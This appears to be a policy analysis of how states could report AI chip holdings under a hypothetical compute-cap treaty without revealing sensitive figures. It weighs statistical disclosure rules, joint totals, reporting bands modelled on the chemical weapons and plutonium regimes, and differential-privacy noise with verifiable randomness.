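In State A, the largest operator holds 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and 1.4 million remain outside the two largest operators. In State C, the largest operator holds 300,000, and only 15,000 remain outside the two largest. State C's middle operator could subtract its own 60,000 from the national total of 375,000 and estimate the largest operator's holding at 315,000, which is 5 percent too high. State B could make the same estimate if it learned the middle operator's holding, perhaps from a company that sold that operator the chips.

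A limit on the largest holder's share of the total can miss this problem. Suppose three operators had 2.0 million, 1.9 million and 100,000. The largest would have only half the total, but the second largest could subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest's holding at 2.1 million, again 5 percent too high. The handbook's chapter favors the p-percent rule for this reason.

According to the chapter, offices should also group contributions by owner before testing. State A's 40 sites belong to only 14 holders, so a regional total covering five sites might look safe even if one company owns all five.

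### Where the tests fall short

State A's total is safe only if readers know little about the smaller holders. An extended version of the p-percent rule allows for a reader who can estimate the remaining contributions to within q percent. If State A's second-largest operator could estimate the smaller holders' combined 1.4 million to within 10 percent, it would know the largest operator's holding to within 140,000, or 8.75 percent, and the total would fail the 10 percent test. The total passes only if that estimate could be off by more than about 11 percent. Some holders may be listed companies that publish what they spend on chips, so an estimate closer than that is quite possible.

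Statistical offices try to keep their limits secret. The US Census Bureau does not publish its value of p, and the handbook's chapter calls this secrecy essential. Treaty states would have to negotiate the limit, so they would all know it. If State C then withheld its total under a 10 percent rule, State B would learn that one or two operators owned almost all of State C's chips. If State B had separately estimated the total at 375,000 chips, it could also calculate that the largest operator had at least about 179,000.

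If State C's largest operator agreed to publication, the rule would protect only the operators that had not agreed. The largest of these is the middle operator, with 60,000 chips. The remaining 15,000 chips are 25 percent of that, so the total would pass. A company might consent for commercial reasons that its government does not share, so a treaty would probably have to leave the decision to the state.

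### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals that are each safe to publish can reveal sensitive information when combined. If State A published a civilian total of 3.9 million and a national total of 4.0 million, anyone could work out that its armed forces had 100,000. This would be possible even if different ministries published the figures months apart. Differences in definitions can also reveal information. If one report counts idle chips and another leaves them out, subtracting one total from the other gives the number of idle chips.

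The simplest remedy is to use only one scope. The treaty's cap covers all chips, so State A would declare the national total and no ministry would publish a civilian total. State A's legislators, investors and electricity planners would then lose a figure they could reasonably want.

Statistical offices usually publish whole tables, and they protect one entry by withholding others. Suppose State A reports by region, in thousands of H100-equivalents:

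| | Civilian | Armed forces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,900 | 60 | 1,960 |
| South | 2,000 | 40 | 2,040 |
| State A | 3,900 | 100 | 4,000 |

State A wants to hide the 60,000 military chips in the north. If it leaves only that entry blank, readers can subtract the northern civilian figure from the northern total (1,960 − 1,900 = 60). Leaving the south's military entry blank as well doesn't help, because the same subtraction works in each row. If State A keeps all the totals, it has to withhold all four regional entries. Even then, the armed forces' total in the bottom row shows that the northern figure is between 0 and 100,000. To hide that total, State A must also withhold the civilian total, which means withholding six of the nine figures to protect one holding.

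Statistical offices use software to choose which figures to withhold with the least loss of information, since people choosing by hand can easily get it wrong. In one of Linehan and Dineen's examples, an office withholds every figure for one region, but a reader can work them all out by subtracting the remaining row from the national totals.

A secretariat that answered questions about a register of sites could make a similar mistake if it checked each answer separately. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, an American primer, warns that users may extract confidential data from such a system through a series of queries. State B could ask for the number of chips north of one line on the map, then north of another line slightly further south. Subtracting the first answer from the second would give the number of chips at the sites in between. To prevent this, the secretariat would have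 to test each answer against all its earlier ones.

### Totals across several countries

State C has too few operators, so it could report together with its neighbours. The neighbours' figures would have to be large enough to disguise those of State C's operators. Linehan and Dineen imagine two uranium mines that earn €100 million of a mining sector's €105 million, so that publishing only the sector's total would hardly disguise the mines' earnings.

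Suppose State C reports with State D, which has 350,000 H100-equivalents, and State E, which has 275,000. Their joint total is 1.0 million. Subtracting the two largest holdings leaves 275,000, which is 73 percent of State C's holding, so the total is safe under the 10 percent rule. The total also shows that all three states comply, because none can have more than 5 million if together they have 1.0 million.

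Joint totals work badly for large states. If State A has 4.0 million H100-equivalents and State B has 3.0 million, their joint total of 7.0 million would not show whether either was under the cap, and each could subtract its own figure to get the other's exactly. A joint total needs at least three parties, and even three may not be enough. If State C joined with 375,000, the total would be 7.375 million, and State B could subtract its own figure and estimate State A's holding at 4.375 million, only 9 percent too high.

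A world total might conceal China's compute better than that of the United States. Based on Epoch AI's data, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about 16 million in the United States and 1.9 million in China. If China subtracted its own chips from the total to estimate the American figure, its answer would be about a quarter too high. If the United States did the same for China, its answer would be more than three times the true figure. Both could get much closer by also subtracting public estimates for the other countries.

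States can also compute a joint total without showing anyone their own figures. In one simple method, State C picks a secret random number, say 7,412, and adds its own figure, 375 (in thousands). It passes the result, 7,787, to State D, which adds its 350 and passes 8,137 to State E. State E adds 275 and returns 8,412 to State C, which subtracts 7,412 and announces the total, 1,000. The states start again from zero whenever a running total reaches an agreed number, such as 10,000, so that a large or small running total gives no hint of any state's figure.

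Cryptographers have stronger versions of this technique, called secure multi-party computation. Baker and colleagues say states should preferably make AI declarations through technology that preserves confidentiality. But the method protects the figures only during the calculation, so States D and E could still pool theirs and subtract them from the announced total to get State C's. And because nobody sees the individual figures, a false one will go unnoticed unless the treaty provides a separate check.

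### What analysts learned from the IMF's reserve totals

A trusted body can do the adding instead, as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) does for central banks. Central banks hold reserves of foreign currencies, and many regard the mix as sensitive for political reasons or because it could move markets. According to *Improving the Analytical Usefulness of the IMF's COFER Data* (Kwende and Nephew, 2025), 149 countries and other holders report their mix to the IMF's quarterly survey, and the IMF publishes only world totals. Only four IMF staff may see the figures for individual countries, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The IMF also keeps contributors' names confidential unless they agree to be identified (Kwende and Nephew, 2025).

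Analysts nevertheless worked out which countries were missing. Prasad (2019), in *Has the dollar lost ground as the dominant international currency?*, recalls working with the data at the IMF in the 1990s, when staff filled gaps with estimates and the published total looked complete. The IMF later put reserves of unknown currency composition into a separate "unallocated" category, which reached $5.5 trillion, or 47 percent of world reserves, by the end of 2013. The IMF did not name the countries holding these reserves, but the size of a country's reserves is often public even when the currency composition is secret. The reserves of China and Saudi Arabia together equalled 83 percent of the unallocated amount, and Prasad concluded that these two countries accounted for most of it.

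China then agreed to report, which created another risk, because readers could have estimated its dollar holdings from the change in the world total. Suppose the total covers $6 trillion, 62 percent of it in dollars. A country with $4 trillion joins, and the dollar's share falls to 60 percent. Dollar holdings have risen from $3.72 trillion to $6 trillion, so if nothing else changed, the newcomer holds $2.28 trillion in dollars, or 57 percent of its reserves. To prevent this, the IMF and China agreed that China would report its reserves in stages over two to three years.

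Analysts still tried to estimate the currency mix of China's reserves. Capital Economics' *What do the new COFER data tell us about China's reserves?* tentatively concluded that China held more dollars, pounds and Australian dollars than average, and fewer euros and yen. CFR's *China's Fake De-Dollarization* treats 55 percent as a reasonable estimate of the dollar's share, slightly below the world average the IMF published for mid-2025. These estimates may refer to different years, but they suggest that phasing in the reports kept outsiders from establishing the mix.

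The protection made the published figures less accurate. The dollar's share of reserves rose to 66 percent in early 2015 and fell to 62 percent by 2018, which some commentators took as a sign that the dollar was losing its dominance. Prasad thinks the fall was probably a statistical artefact, because China had good reason to report its dollar holdings first. For the longer period from 2015 to 2020, *Drivers of Dollar Share in Foreign Exchange Reserves* (Goldberg and Hannaoui 2026) finds that countries already holding a relatively small share of their reserves in dollars, notably Switzerland, built up their reserves, which lowered the world average even without any change in preferences. Goldberg and Hannaoui could not get this from the IMF's totals, so they used estimates for individual countries that researchers had assembled from other sources.

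Holdings are also very concentrated. In 2023, China held more than a quarter of world reserves, while 90 percent of countries together held less than a quarter. A large country that starts or stops reporting can therefore shift the total enough to reveal the mix of its reserves. Kwende and Nephew explain that the IMF used to smooth such shifts, and acknowledge that smoothing could hide real trends or create false ones.

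Since its figures for the third quarter of 2025, the IMF has estimated all missing data. If a country with more than 2 percent of world reserves and an unusual currency mix stops reporting, staff reuse its last reported shares for a year. After that, each quarter's estimate is 80 percent the previous estimate and 20 percent the average of similar countries. After four quarters of this, the country's last report still makes up 41 percent of the estimate. The new method raised the dollar's published share for mid-2025 from 56.3 to 57.1 percent, although no central bank had changed its holdings.

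A joint chip total would have the same weakness whenever the group's membership changed. If State F joined States C, D and E and their total rose from 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents in the next report, readers would know that State F had about 300,000. The secretariat could hide this by phasing in State F's chips over three years, and a total so far below the 5 million cap would still show that all four states were complying. But if a group's total were close to the cap, the phased-in figure could stay under the cap after the true total had passed it, so the secretariat could no longer use that figure to show that every member was complying. The IMF can accept some distortion because its totals do not have to show whether a country is obeying a rule.

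## Reporting in bands and rounded figures

A small state can hide its chips in a joint total with its neighbours. State A is too large for that, but it can report its own total less precisely. The parties agree once on a set of edges, such as 2.5 and 5 million H100-equivalents, and each state then reports only which edges its total lies between. Rounding works the same way. If a state rounds to the nearest million, a report of 4 million shows only that its total is between 3.5 and 4.5 million.

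### Chemical production in ranges

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also have peaceful uses, so inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention cover many commercial plants as well as military ones, as Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. A chip treaty would face a similar mix of commercial and military sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention groups the most worrying chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as triethanolamine. Under the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare each site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year and give its output in one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection. Because one range ends at 200 tonnes,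 the declared range generally shows whether inspectors may visit, without revealing whether a large site made 1,100 tonnes or 9,000. The UK government's guidance for British companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), still uses the 30-tonne and 200-tonne thresholds.

Reporting is coarser for less dangerous chemicals. For most organic chemicals outside its schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention uses only three ranges, divided at 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. For the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, sites must report actual quantities. States should give these to three figures, according to the *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty.

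Member states have complained about how the OPCW uses this information, though not specifically about the ranges. In 2008 and 2010 they called for inspections to focus on the most important sites. According to the OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011), two ambassadors who led talks on the problem recommended solving it without requiring states to declare more. The director-general changed the weight given to each type of product in choosing sites but kept the weights for output the same. Perhaps the ranges were good enough, or states would not have agreed to narrower ones. The UK government tells companies to give their declarations of unscheduled chemicals "the lowest appropriate classification", which suggests that it does not consider most of them very sensitive.

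Other declared figures can reveal what a range is meant to hide. States must also declare national production of each Schedule 3 chemical as a quantity. If only one site in a country makes the chemical, anyone who sees both reports knows that site's output to three significant figures. State C would have nearly the same problem if it declared its operators in bands but its national total exactly.

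The OPCW handbook also deals with two details that a chip treaty would have to settle:

- **Missing reports.** Some states stop reporting a site when its output falls below the threshold, and the OPCW can't tell whether output fell or someone forgot the form. The handbook suggests filing a report that says "below the lowest range". Under a chip treaty, State C should likewise have to declare "up to 1.25 million" each time.
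- **Totals exactly on an edge.** A site that makes exactly 1,000 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical goes in the lower range, but one that makes exactly 1,000 tonnes of unscheduled chemicals goes in the higher. The invented treaty allows totals "at or below" 5 million, so a state with exactly 5 million has to go in the lower band.

### Plutonium to the nearest 100 kilograms

In 1997 nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency published them as INFCIRC/549, *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998). Each year, states publish their holdings of separated plutonium rounded to 100 kilograms, with the previous year's figures beside them. They round their estimates of plutonium in spent reactor fuel to 1,000 kilograms. Governments agreed to consider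 a country's published holdings before shipping plutonium to it. Because the guidelines set no limit on how much a country may hold, the figures did not need to be precise enough to show whether a country had exceeded one.

A fixed rounding step protects small holders more than large ones. Britain reported 92.7 tonnes in the stores of its reprocessing plants at the end of 2003, so readers knew the figure to within about 0.05 percent. Japan reported 0.7 tonnes in the same category, which readers knew only to within 7 percent.

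Rounding withholds some detail, since states should know their separated plutonium stocks to well within 100 kilograms, as the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, points out in *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2005). Readers can still follow changes closely. ISIS's 2010 paper of the same title adds up the declarations for seven countries and finds 256 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2008, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier.

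Some states reported more precisely than the guidelines asked. Germany, for example, gave one of its holdings for 1999 as 0.58 tonnes. When states wanted to hide something, they left it out. Germany and Belgium did not say how much of the plutonium on their territory belonged to other countries, and China did not promise an estimate for spent fuel. China and Russia said they would report surplus military plutonium only after transferring it to peaceful use. ISIS complained about such gaps. If chip-owning states behaved the same way, a treaty would need firm rules on what to count as well as how to round it.

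### Where to put the edges

Suppose the invented treaty sets edges at 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 million H100-equivalents. The table compares these with two other sets of edges.

| Edges, in millions | State A (4.0 million) declares | State C (375,000) declares | Do the reports show compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10 | 2.5 to 5 million | Up to 1.25 million | Yes, for both |
| 1.5, 3, 6, 12 | 3 to 6 million | Up to 1.5 million | Only for State C |
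| Every 0.25 | 3.75 to 4 million | 0.25 to 0.5 million | Yes, for both |

The second set fails because the band from 3 to 6 million straddles the cap. A state with 4.0 million and a state with 5.8 million would make the same declaration, although only the first is complying. Under the evenly spread prior used earlier, State B starts with a 67 percent probability that State A is under the cap, and a declaration of "3 to 6 million" raises it to only 74 percent. Yet this band reveals as many bits about the total as "2.5 to 5 million", which would show that State A is under the cap.

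Ordinary rounding can cause the same failure. A state with 5.4 million that rounds to the nearest million reports 5 million and appears to comply. Rounding up to the next million avoids this, because a reported 5 million then means more than 4 million and at most 5 million.

The third set answers the compliance question but gives State A's total to within about 6 percent, which protects it very little. Bands that widen in proportion to the quantity work better when quantities differ by large factors. State C's smallest operator has 15,000 H100-equivalents and State A's largest has 1.6 million, more than 100 times as many. Equal bands narrow enough to separate State C's two smaller operators might be 50,000 wide. It would take 32 of them to reach 1.6 million, and the top band would give the holding of State A's largest operator to within 3 percent. Seven bands, each twice as wide as the one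 before, would cover everything from 12,500 to 1.6 million and show the size of every operator only to within a factor of two.

Reporting each site in a band whose upper limit is twice its lower limit would still reveal a good deal about the national total, because the errors in estimating individual sites partly cancel when added together. If State A's 40 sites all fell in one such band, with their true sizes spread evenly across it on a logarithmic scale, State B could typically estimate the total to within about 3 percent. To hide its total, State A would do better to declare one band for the whole country.

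Even with a well-placed band edge, counting error can put a state in the wrong band. With an error of 6 percent, a state whose true total was anywhere between 4.7 and 5.3 million could honestly declare itself on either side of the cap. The band doesn't show how close the total is to the cap, so State B would not know there was any doubt.

### What a change of band reveals

While a state's total stays in one band, readers of its reports learn nothing new. When the total moves up a band, they learn that it has just passed a known threshold. The sooner they hear, the more closely they can estimate the total.

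The OPCW requires states to announce an upward change in a Schedule 3 site's expected range at least five days before the extra production begins. Suppose a chip treaty copied this rule, and State A announced that a delivery of 25,000 H100-equivalents would take it over 2.5 million. State B would know State A's total that day to within 1 percent. If State A instead reported once a year and was adding 100,000 a month, State B could narrow the total only to between 2.5 and 3.7 million, and it would need to know the rate of growth to do that.

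State B can estimate that rate from the dates of two band changes. Suppose State A passed 1.25 million 33 months ago and 2.5 million 18 months ago. It added 1.25 million in 15 months, or about 83,000 a month. If it kept up that pace, it now has 4.0 million, which is its true total. If its stock had kept doubling every 15 months, it would have passed 5 million three months ago, but its band has not changed since it passed 2.5 million. A band therefore hides the size of a steady stock much better than that of a growing one.

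A state's total can also cross into another band without the state buying anything. One entry for spent fuel rose from 13 to 15 tonnes in the American plutonium figures for the end of 1997, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1999). The United States explained in a note that the whole increase was a data correction. A state that corrected its chip count could look as if it had bought thousands of chips. If it explained the correction, it would reveal that its total was close to the edge of a band.

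States also have a reason to keep their totals just below the edge of a band. State A could hold its total at 2.45 million on the reporting date by postponing a delivery, or by leaving new chips in their crates if the treaty counted them only from installation. Readers who expected this would assume that a state reporting "1.25 to 2.5 million" probably had close to 2.5 million, and would overestimate a state that had 1.4 million. They couldn't check, because the bands would hide any bunching of totals below an edge.

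A state that stops short of 5 million is complying with the treaty. Stopping short of a lower band edge matters more if crossing that edge brings extra scrutiny. A chemical site, for example, has a reason to stop at 200 tonnes to avoid inspection. When a site's output of unscheduled chemicals reaches 1,000 tonnes, the OPCW also triples one of the weights it uses to select sites for inspection, then returns it to its original value at 10,000 tonnes.

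### What stays hidden inside a band

State A could grow from 2.6 to 4.9 million H100-equivalents without changing its declaration. At 40 percent of peak speed, the additional 2.3 million could complete a run of 7 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times the treaty's threshold for notice, in 90 days. State B would know that State A was under the cap, but not that it was within 2 percent of it. A cautious State B might assume that State A was always at the top of its band and build up its own stock to match.

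Plutonium declarations show how arbitrary bands can be. Between 1996 and 2003, the plutonium stored at Britain's reprocessing plants grew from 52.1 to 92.7 tonnes, according to declarations that ISIS collected. A band of 50 to 100 tonnes would have hidden the whole increase. France's equivalent stock rose from 48.4 tonnes in 1997 to 55.0 in 1999 and was back at 48.7 in 2002. France would have moved into that band and out again, although its rise was only about a sixth of Britain's.

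Fixed edges also become less useful as stocks grow. If State C's stock doubled every year, it would be in State A's band in less than three years. Once every large state was between 2.5 and 5 million, the bands would no longer distinguish them, and each report would show little more than that the state was under the cap. The cap may need to change too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests updating compute thresholds as better algorithms reduce the compute that dangerous AI development needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its ranges in the treaty text, which would probably be a mistake for chips. Negotiators could instead put the edges in an annex that a joint body can revise.

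### Remedies and their costs

A warning band just below the cap would deal with the worst of the hidden growth. If the treaty added an edge at 4.5 million, a state that declared "4.5 to 5 million" would alert the others that it was close to the limit, and the treaty could then require more frequent reports or inspections. The state in the warning band would give up the most secrecy, since everyone would know its total to within about 5 percent. A narrower band would add little, because the counting error is 6 percent. Other states would also reveal slightly more. State A's band, for example, would shrink from 2.5–5 million to 2.5–4.5 million. States could also keep their totals just below the new edge to avoid the warning band.

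Scheduled revision keeps band edges useful, but it can also reveal the totals that the bands are meant to hide. Suppose the parties raise the cap to 7 million and move the edge below it from 2.5 to 3.5 million. State A declares "2.5 to 5 million" under the old edges and "3.5 to 7 million" under the new ones. If State A has bought no chips in between, State B can infer from the two declarations that the total is between 3.5 and 5 million. The parties can avoid this by doubling every edge at once. The new edges of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 million would mostly match the old ones, and State A would declare the same band as before.

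The timing of revisions is harder to settle. The nine governments that adopted the plutonium guidelines agreed to be ready to review them after five years or more. A chip stock that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in five years, so more frequent revisions would suit chips better. But each revision would reopen the negotiation, and a state near the edge of a band would have an interest in where the new edge was set.

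The treaty could also have states report the band they held for most of the year. A state could then no longer avoid a higher band by postponing a delivery for a few days around the reporting date, and a state whose total fluctuated around an edge would not have to keep announcing changes. The rule would also make the date of a crossing less precise than immediate notice would. If State A first declared "2.5 to 5 million" for 2030, it would have passed 2.5 million between about July 2029 and July 2030. If it added 100,000 H100-equivalents a month, its total at the end of 2030 would be between 3.1 and 4.3 million. A year-end count would leave an equally wide range, from 2.5 to 3.7 million, so the rule would add little privacy compared with that count.

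The rule is dangerous at the cap of 5 million H100-equivalents. A state could hold 8 million for five months, long enough for a very large training run, then sell or dismantle the extra chips and truthfully report "2.5 to 5 million". States would therefore also have to declare whether their total had exceeded 5 million at any time during the year.

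## Adding random noise to national reports

Reporting a band hides a state's total until the total crosses an edge. If the state announces the crossing immediately, it can reveal its total to within 1 percent. Random noise avoids this problem because it has no edges. State A would add a random number to its 4.0 million H100-equivalents and publish the sum, perhaps 4.13 million. State B would know how large the random number was likely to be, but not its exact value.

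Statisticians have long published noisy figures, but nobody appears to have proposed them for arms control or compute declarations. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) surveys the cryptographic tools researchers have suggested for arms control, such as commitments and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else), but does not list noise among them. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) suggest that a state commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it in stages, which delays disclosure but adds no noise. The figures for States A and C below therefore come from applying general formulas to the invented treaty, and no government or treaty body has tested them.

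### What the guarantee means

Differential privacy compares two versions of the same data that differ in one item. For a state, one version might include a secret military programme and the other leave it out. A reporting method is differentially private if, for every set E of possible reports,

P(report in E, with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(report in E, without the item)

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures how much the report can reveal about the item. At ε = 0 the report is equally likely either way and carries no information. As ε grows, the report approaches the true figure. A looser definition, which Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, also give, adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side.

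At ε = 1, one report can multiply or divide State B's odds by at most e^ε, or about 2.72. If State B thinks there is an even chance that State A has a hidden programme of 100,000 chips, a report can't raise that probability above 73 percent or lower it below 27 percent. If State B starts at 10 percent, a report can't raise the probability above about 23 percent.

This limit holds whatever State B already knows. Even if State B knew exactly what State A's companies owned, subtracting that from a noisy total would only make the programme seem more or less likely. Abowd and colleagues contrast this with withholding figures from a table, where a reader who learns one withheld figure may be able to work out many others. Later analysis of the noisy report can't weaken the limit either, which partly answers Daley's worry that analysts will keep old declarations until they have better tools. Adding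 noise can't stop State B from finding the programme some other way.

The method also suits a negotiated treaty because its rules can be public. A statistical office can publish its code and its ε as long as it keeps the random numbers secret.

The usual way to provide the guarantee for a total is the Laplace mechanism, which draws noise from a distribution with scale

b = (largest effect of one item on the total) / ε

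Values near zero are the most likely, and the chance that the noise exceeds t in a given direction is ½ × e^(−t/b). About 95 percent of draws fall within 3b of zero.

### What counts as one item

In a census, one item is a person, who changes a population count by one. A state reporting its compute has to choose whether one item is a chip, a programme, a site or a company, and that choice determines how much noise the report needs. The table uses ε = 1 and gives the chance that a state's report puts it on the wrong side of the 5 million cap.

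| Item to hide | Largest effect, in H100-equivalents | 95 percent range of the noise | State A (4.0 million) appears over the cap | A violator (5.3 million) appears under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 1 | ±3 | Never | Never |
| A military programme | 100,000 | ±300,000 | Under 0.01% | 2.5% |
| State A's largest site | 800,000 | ±2.4 million | 14% | 34% |
| State A's largest operator | 1,600,000 | ±4.8 million | 27% | 41% |

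Hiding one chip takes so little noise that the reported total barely changes, but no government needs to hide a single chip. Hiding the programme makes State A's total uncertain by about 7.5 percent either way, which State A could probably accept. With enough noise to hide the largest site, the reported total could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.4 million, which is useless for checking a cap of 5 million.

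State C can't hide its main site and still report a meaningful total. If its largest operator keeps all 300,000 of its chips in one place, hiding that site takes noise with a range of ±900,000 on a true total of 375,000, and 14 percent of reports would be negative. Raising negative reports to zero would make the average report 43,000 too high. The US Census Bureau ran into the same bias when it required noisy counts of small groups to be zero or more. State C's report would still show that it was far below the cap, but it could say that without publishing a number.

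If each state matched the noise scale to its own largest site and then published the scale, as the method allows, it would reveal the size of that site. The treaty would therefore have to set one scale for all states. A scale of 100,000 would protect State A's military programme at ε = 1, but its largest site only at ε = 8, which is hardly any protection.

Statisticians often handle large items by capping how much each can add to the total. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, calls this contribution bounding and lists it, with noise, as the usual way to achieve differential privacy. A compute treaty might count no more than 100,000 chips at each site. The count would then omit 700,000 chips at State A's largest site, and a violator could hide excess chips by building bigger sites.

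### Noise beside a cap

Even the modest noise that hides a 100,000-chip programme causes frequent false alarms near the 5 million cap. A compliant state with 4.9 million chips is one scale below the cap, so its report comes out over the cap ½ × e^(−1), or 18 percent, of the time. If it reported once a year for ten years, it would have an 87 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The rate of missed violations is tolerable, since a violator with 5.3 million chips is three scales over the cap and its report comes out under it ½ × e^(−3), or 2.5 percent, of the time.

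Negotiators could count only reports above 5.3 million as evidence of a violation. A state with exactly 5.0 million would then set off a false alarm 2.5 percent of the time, but a violator with 5.3 million would escape detection half the time. A state could also protect itself from false alarms by staying at or below 4.7 million, which would mean giving up 6 percent of its allowance. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, an 18 percent rate of false alarms would probably make a deal harder to sustain.

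Noise also hides the total less well than a band does. With the evenly spread prior used earlier, a report with noise of scale 100,000 gives State B about 3.9 bits of information on average, compared with 1.58 for the band from 2.5 to 5 million. If the declaration is true, the band also settles the compliance question with certainty.

Adding noise hides a programme better than reporting a range when the reader already knows nearly all of the state's other holdings. If State B knew that State A's companies held 2.45 million H100-equivalents, and State A declared "2.5 to 5 million", State B could infer that somebody else held at least 50,000 H100-equivalents. A noisy total has no range boundary that could reveal the programme in this way. So noise is mainly useful to a state that wants to protect one programme of known maximum size and is well below the cap.

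### What repeated reports reveal

State B can reduce the noise by averaging State A's reports. Suppose State A reports every quarter for two years and its total does not change. Each report has a typical error (standard deviation) of 141,000. The average of eight independent reports has a typical error of 141,000 / √8, or about 50,000. The 95 percent range shrinks from ±300,000 to about ±100,000, and State B begins to be able to detect a programme of 100,000 chips.

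Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the ε values of separate reports. Eight reports at ε = 1 have a combined ε of 8, so they could multiply State B's odds that the programme exists by at most e^8, or about 3,000. In the worst case, State B could go from thinking the programme is as likely as not to being nearly certain it exists. To keep the combined ε at 1, each report would need ε = 1/8 and a noise scale of 800,000, which would make it as vague as a report that hides State A's largest site.

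Adding up the privacy losses of separate reports overstates the total when there are many, so the Census Bureau used a tighter accounting method called zero-concentrated differential privacy, with noise from the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Its loss parameter, ρ, equals Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the largest effect of one item and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The ρ values of separate reports also add up, but each report needs only √8, or about 2.8, times as much noise to keep the total ρ of eight reports equal to that of one. A treaty with no end date would still eventually exceed any fixed limit on the total.

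State A might instead draw the noise once and add it to every report. Averaging the reports would then not remove the noise, much as repeated readings did not help the inspector in Macdonald and Kemp's simulation with a secret key. But if State A's total grew from 4.0 to 4.2 million chips, State B could subtract one report from the other and get the exact growth of 200,000. If the growth came from one new site, State B would know that site's size.

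### Who draws the random number

A state that draws its own noise can keep redrawing until it gets a number it wants to publish. A violator with 5.3 million has a 2.5 percent chance of a draw that puts it under the cap, so it would need about 40 draws on average, which a computer can make in well under a second. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) says noise could be a "perfect alibi" for a dishonest publisher, because revealing the random number to prove its honesty would undo the protection.

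The secretariat could draw the random number, but it would first have to see the exact total. If states trusted it with that total, it could simply announce whether the total was under the cap, without any false alarms. Alternatively, each site could add noise before reporting to anyone, so that nobody outside the site had its exact figure. Abowd and colleagues note that this arrangement is less accurate for the same level of privacy. If each of State A's 40 sites added noise of scale 100,000, the national total would have a 95 percent range of about ±1.8 million, six times as wide as with a single draw.

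States A and B could also generate the number together. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a commitment to it, so that neither can change its choice after seeing the other's. They then reveal both numbers and add them, starting again from zero at an agreed limit. The result is random if at least one state chose its number at random. But State B then knows the noise and can subtract it from State A's report.

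Biswas and Cormode solve this by mixing secret and public coin flips:

1. State A flips a set of coins in private, writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and commits to every result.
2. The two states generate the same number of public coin flips together.
3. Wherever the public coin is a 1, State A switches its private result from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.
4. State A adds up the switched results, adds that sum to its total, and publishes the answer.

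State A can't rig the noise, because it committed to its private coins before the public ones existed, and State B can't subtract the noise, because it never sees the private coins. The commitments are of a type that anyone can combine into a commitment to the sum of the committed numbers. To check the arithmetic, State B combines the commitments to State A's total and its switched coins, and checks the result against the published figure. State A also has to prove that each private coin is a 0 or a 1, since a "coin" worth 500 would let it shift the total.

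The guarantee reduces accuracy. Biswas and Cormode use the formula ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ)/n) for n coins, so ε = 1 with δ = 0.001 takes 760 coins. To hide a programme of 100,000 chips, each coin has to be worth 100,000 chips. After State B subtracts the average value of the coins, the 95 percent range is still about ±2.7 million chips. The formula overestimates the number of coins needed. A direct calculation shows that 50 would meet the same standard, with a range of about ±700,000, which is still more than twice the Laplace range. State A would also have to round its total to the nearest 100,000 before adding the noise, because noise in steps of 100,000 leaves the smaller digits unchanged.

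Other researchers are working on proofs for better kinds of noise. *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling* (2022) presents a polling method in which the respondent and the pollster both contribute randomness. *VDDP* (2025) extends verification to more accurate mechanisms and to data held by several parties.

State A learns the noise before it publishes, so a violator could break off the session, blame a technical fault and try again until it got a helpful draw. Biswas and Cormode don't count a walkout as a breach of security, because the other side notices it and ignores the output. To prevent repeated attempts, a treaty would have to treat an abandoned session as a missing declaration. The proof shows only that State A added properly generated noise to the total it had committed to. State A could commit to 4.0 million chips and own 5.3 million, so inspectors would still have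 to count chips.

Biswas and Cormode also prove that no such method can protect both sides against opponents with unlimited computing power. Either the publisher could cheat undetected or the reader could learn what the noise was meant to hide. Any treaty version would therefore depend on mathematical problems that neither state can solve in practice, and those problems must remain too hard to solve for as long as old reports are to stay secret.

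Ordinary software errors may be the more immediate danger. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that subtle flaws in random number generation have caused serious failures. It presents SampCert, which Amazon's cloud business uses, a set of programs for drawing Laplace and Gaussian noise with machine-checked proofs that they are correct. Two rival states could inspect code like that before relying on it.

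### The 2020 United States census

The largest official test of differential privacy was the 2020 US census. From 1990 to 2010 the Census Bureau protected people's privacy mainly by swapping some households' records between places. In 2017 it decided that earlier methods would not withstand known attacks, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022). In one such attack, outsiders with enough computing power could reconstruct individual records from the published tables. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, writes that the Bureau chose differential privacy because, of the methods that stopped that attack, it kept the data most useful.

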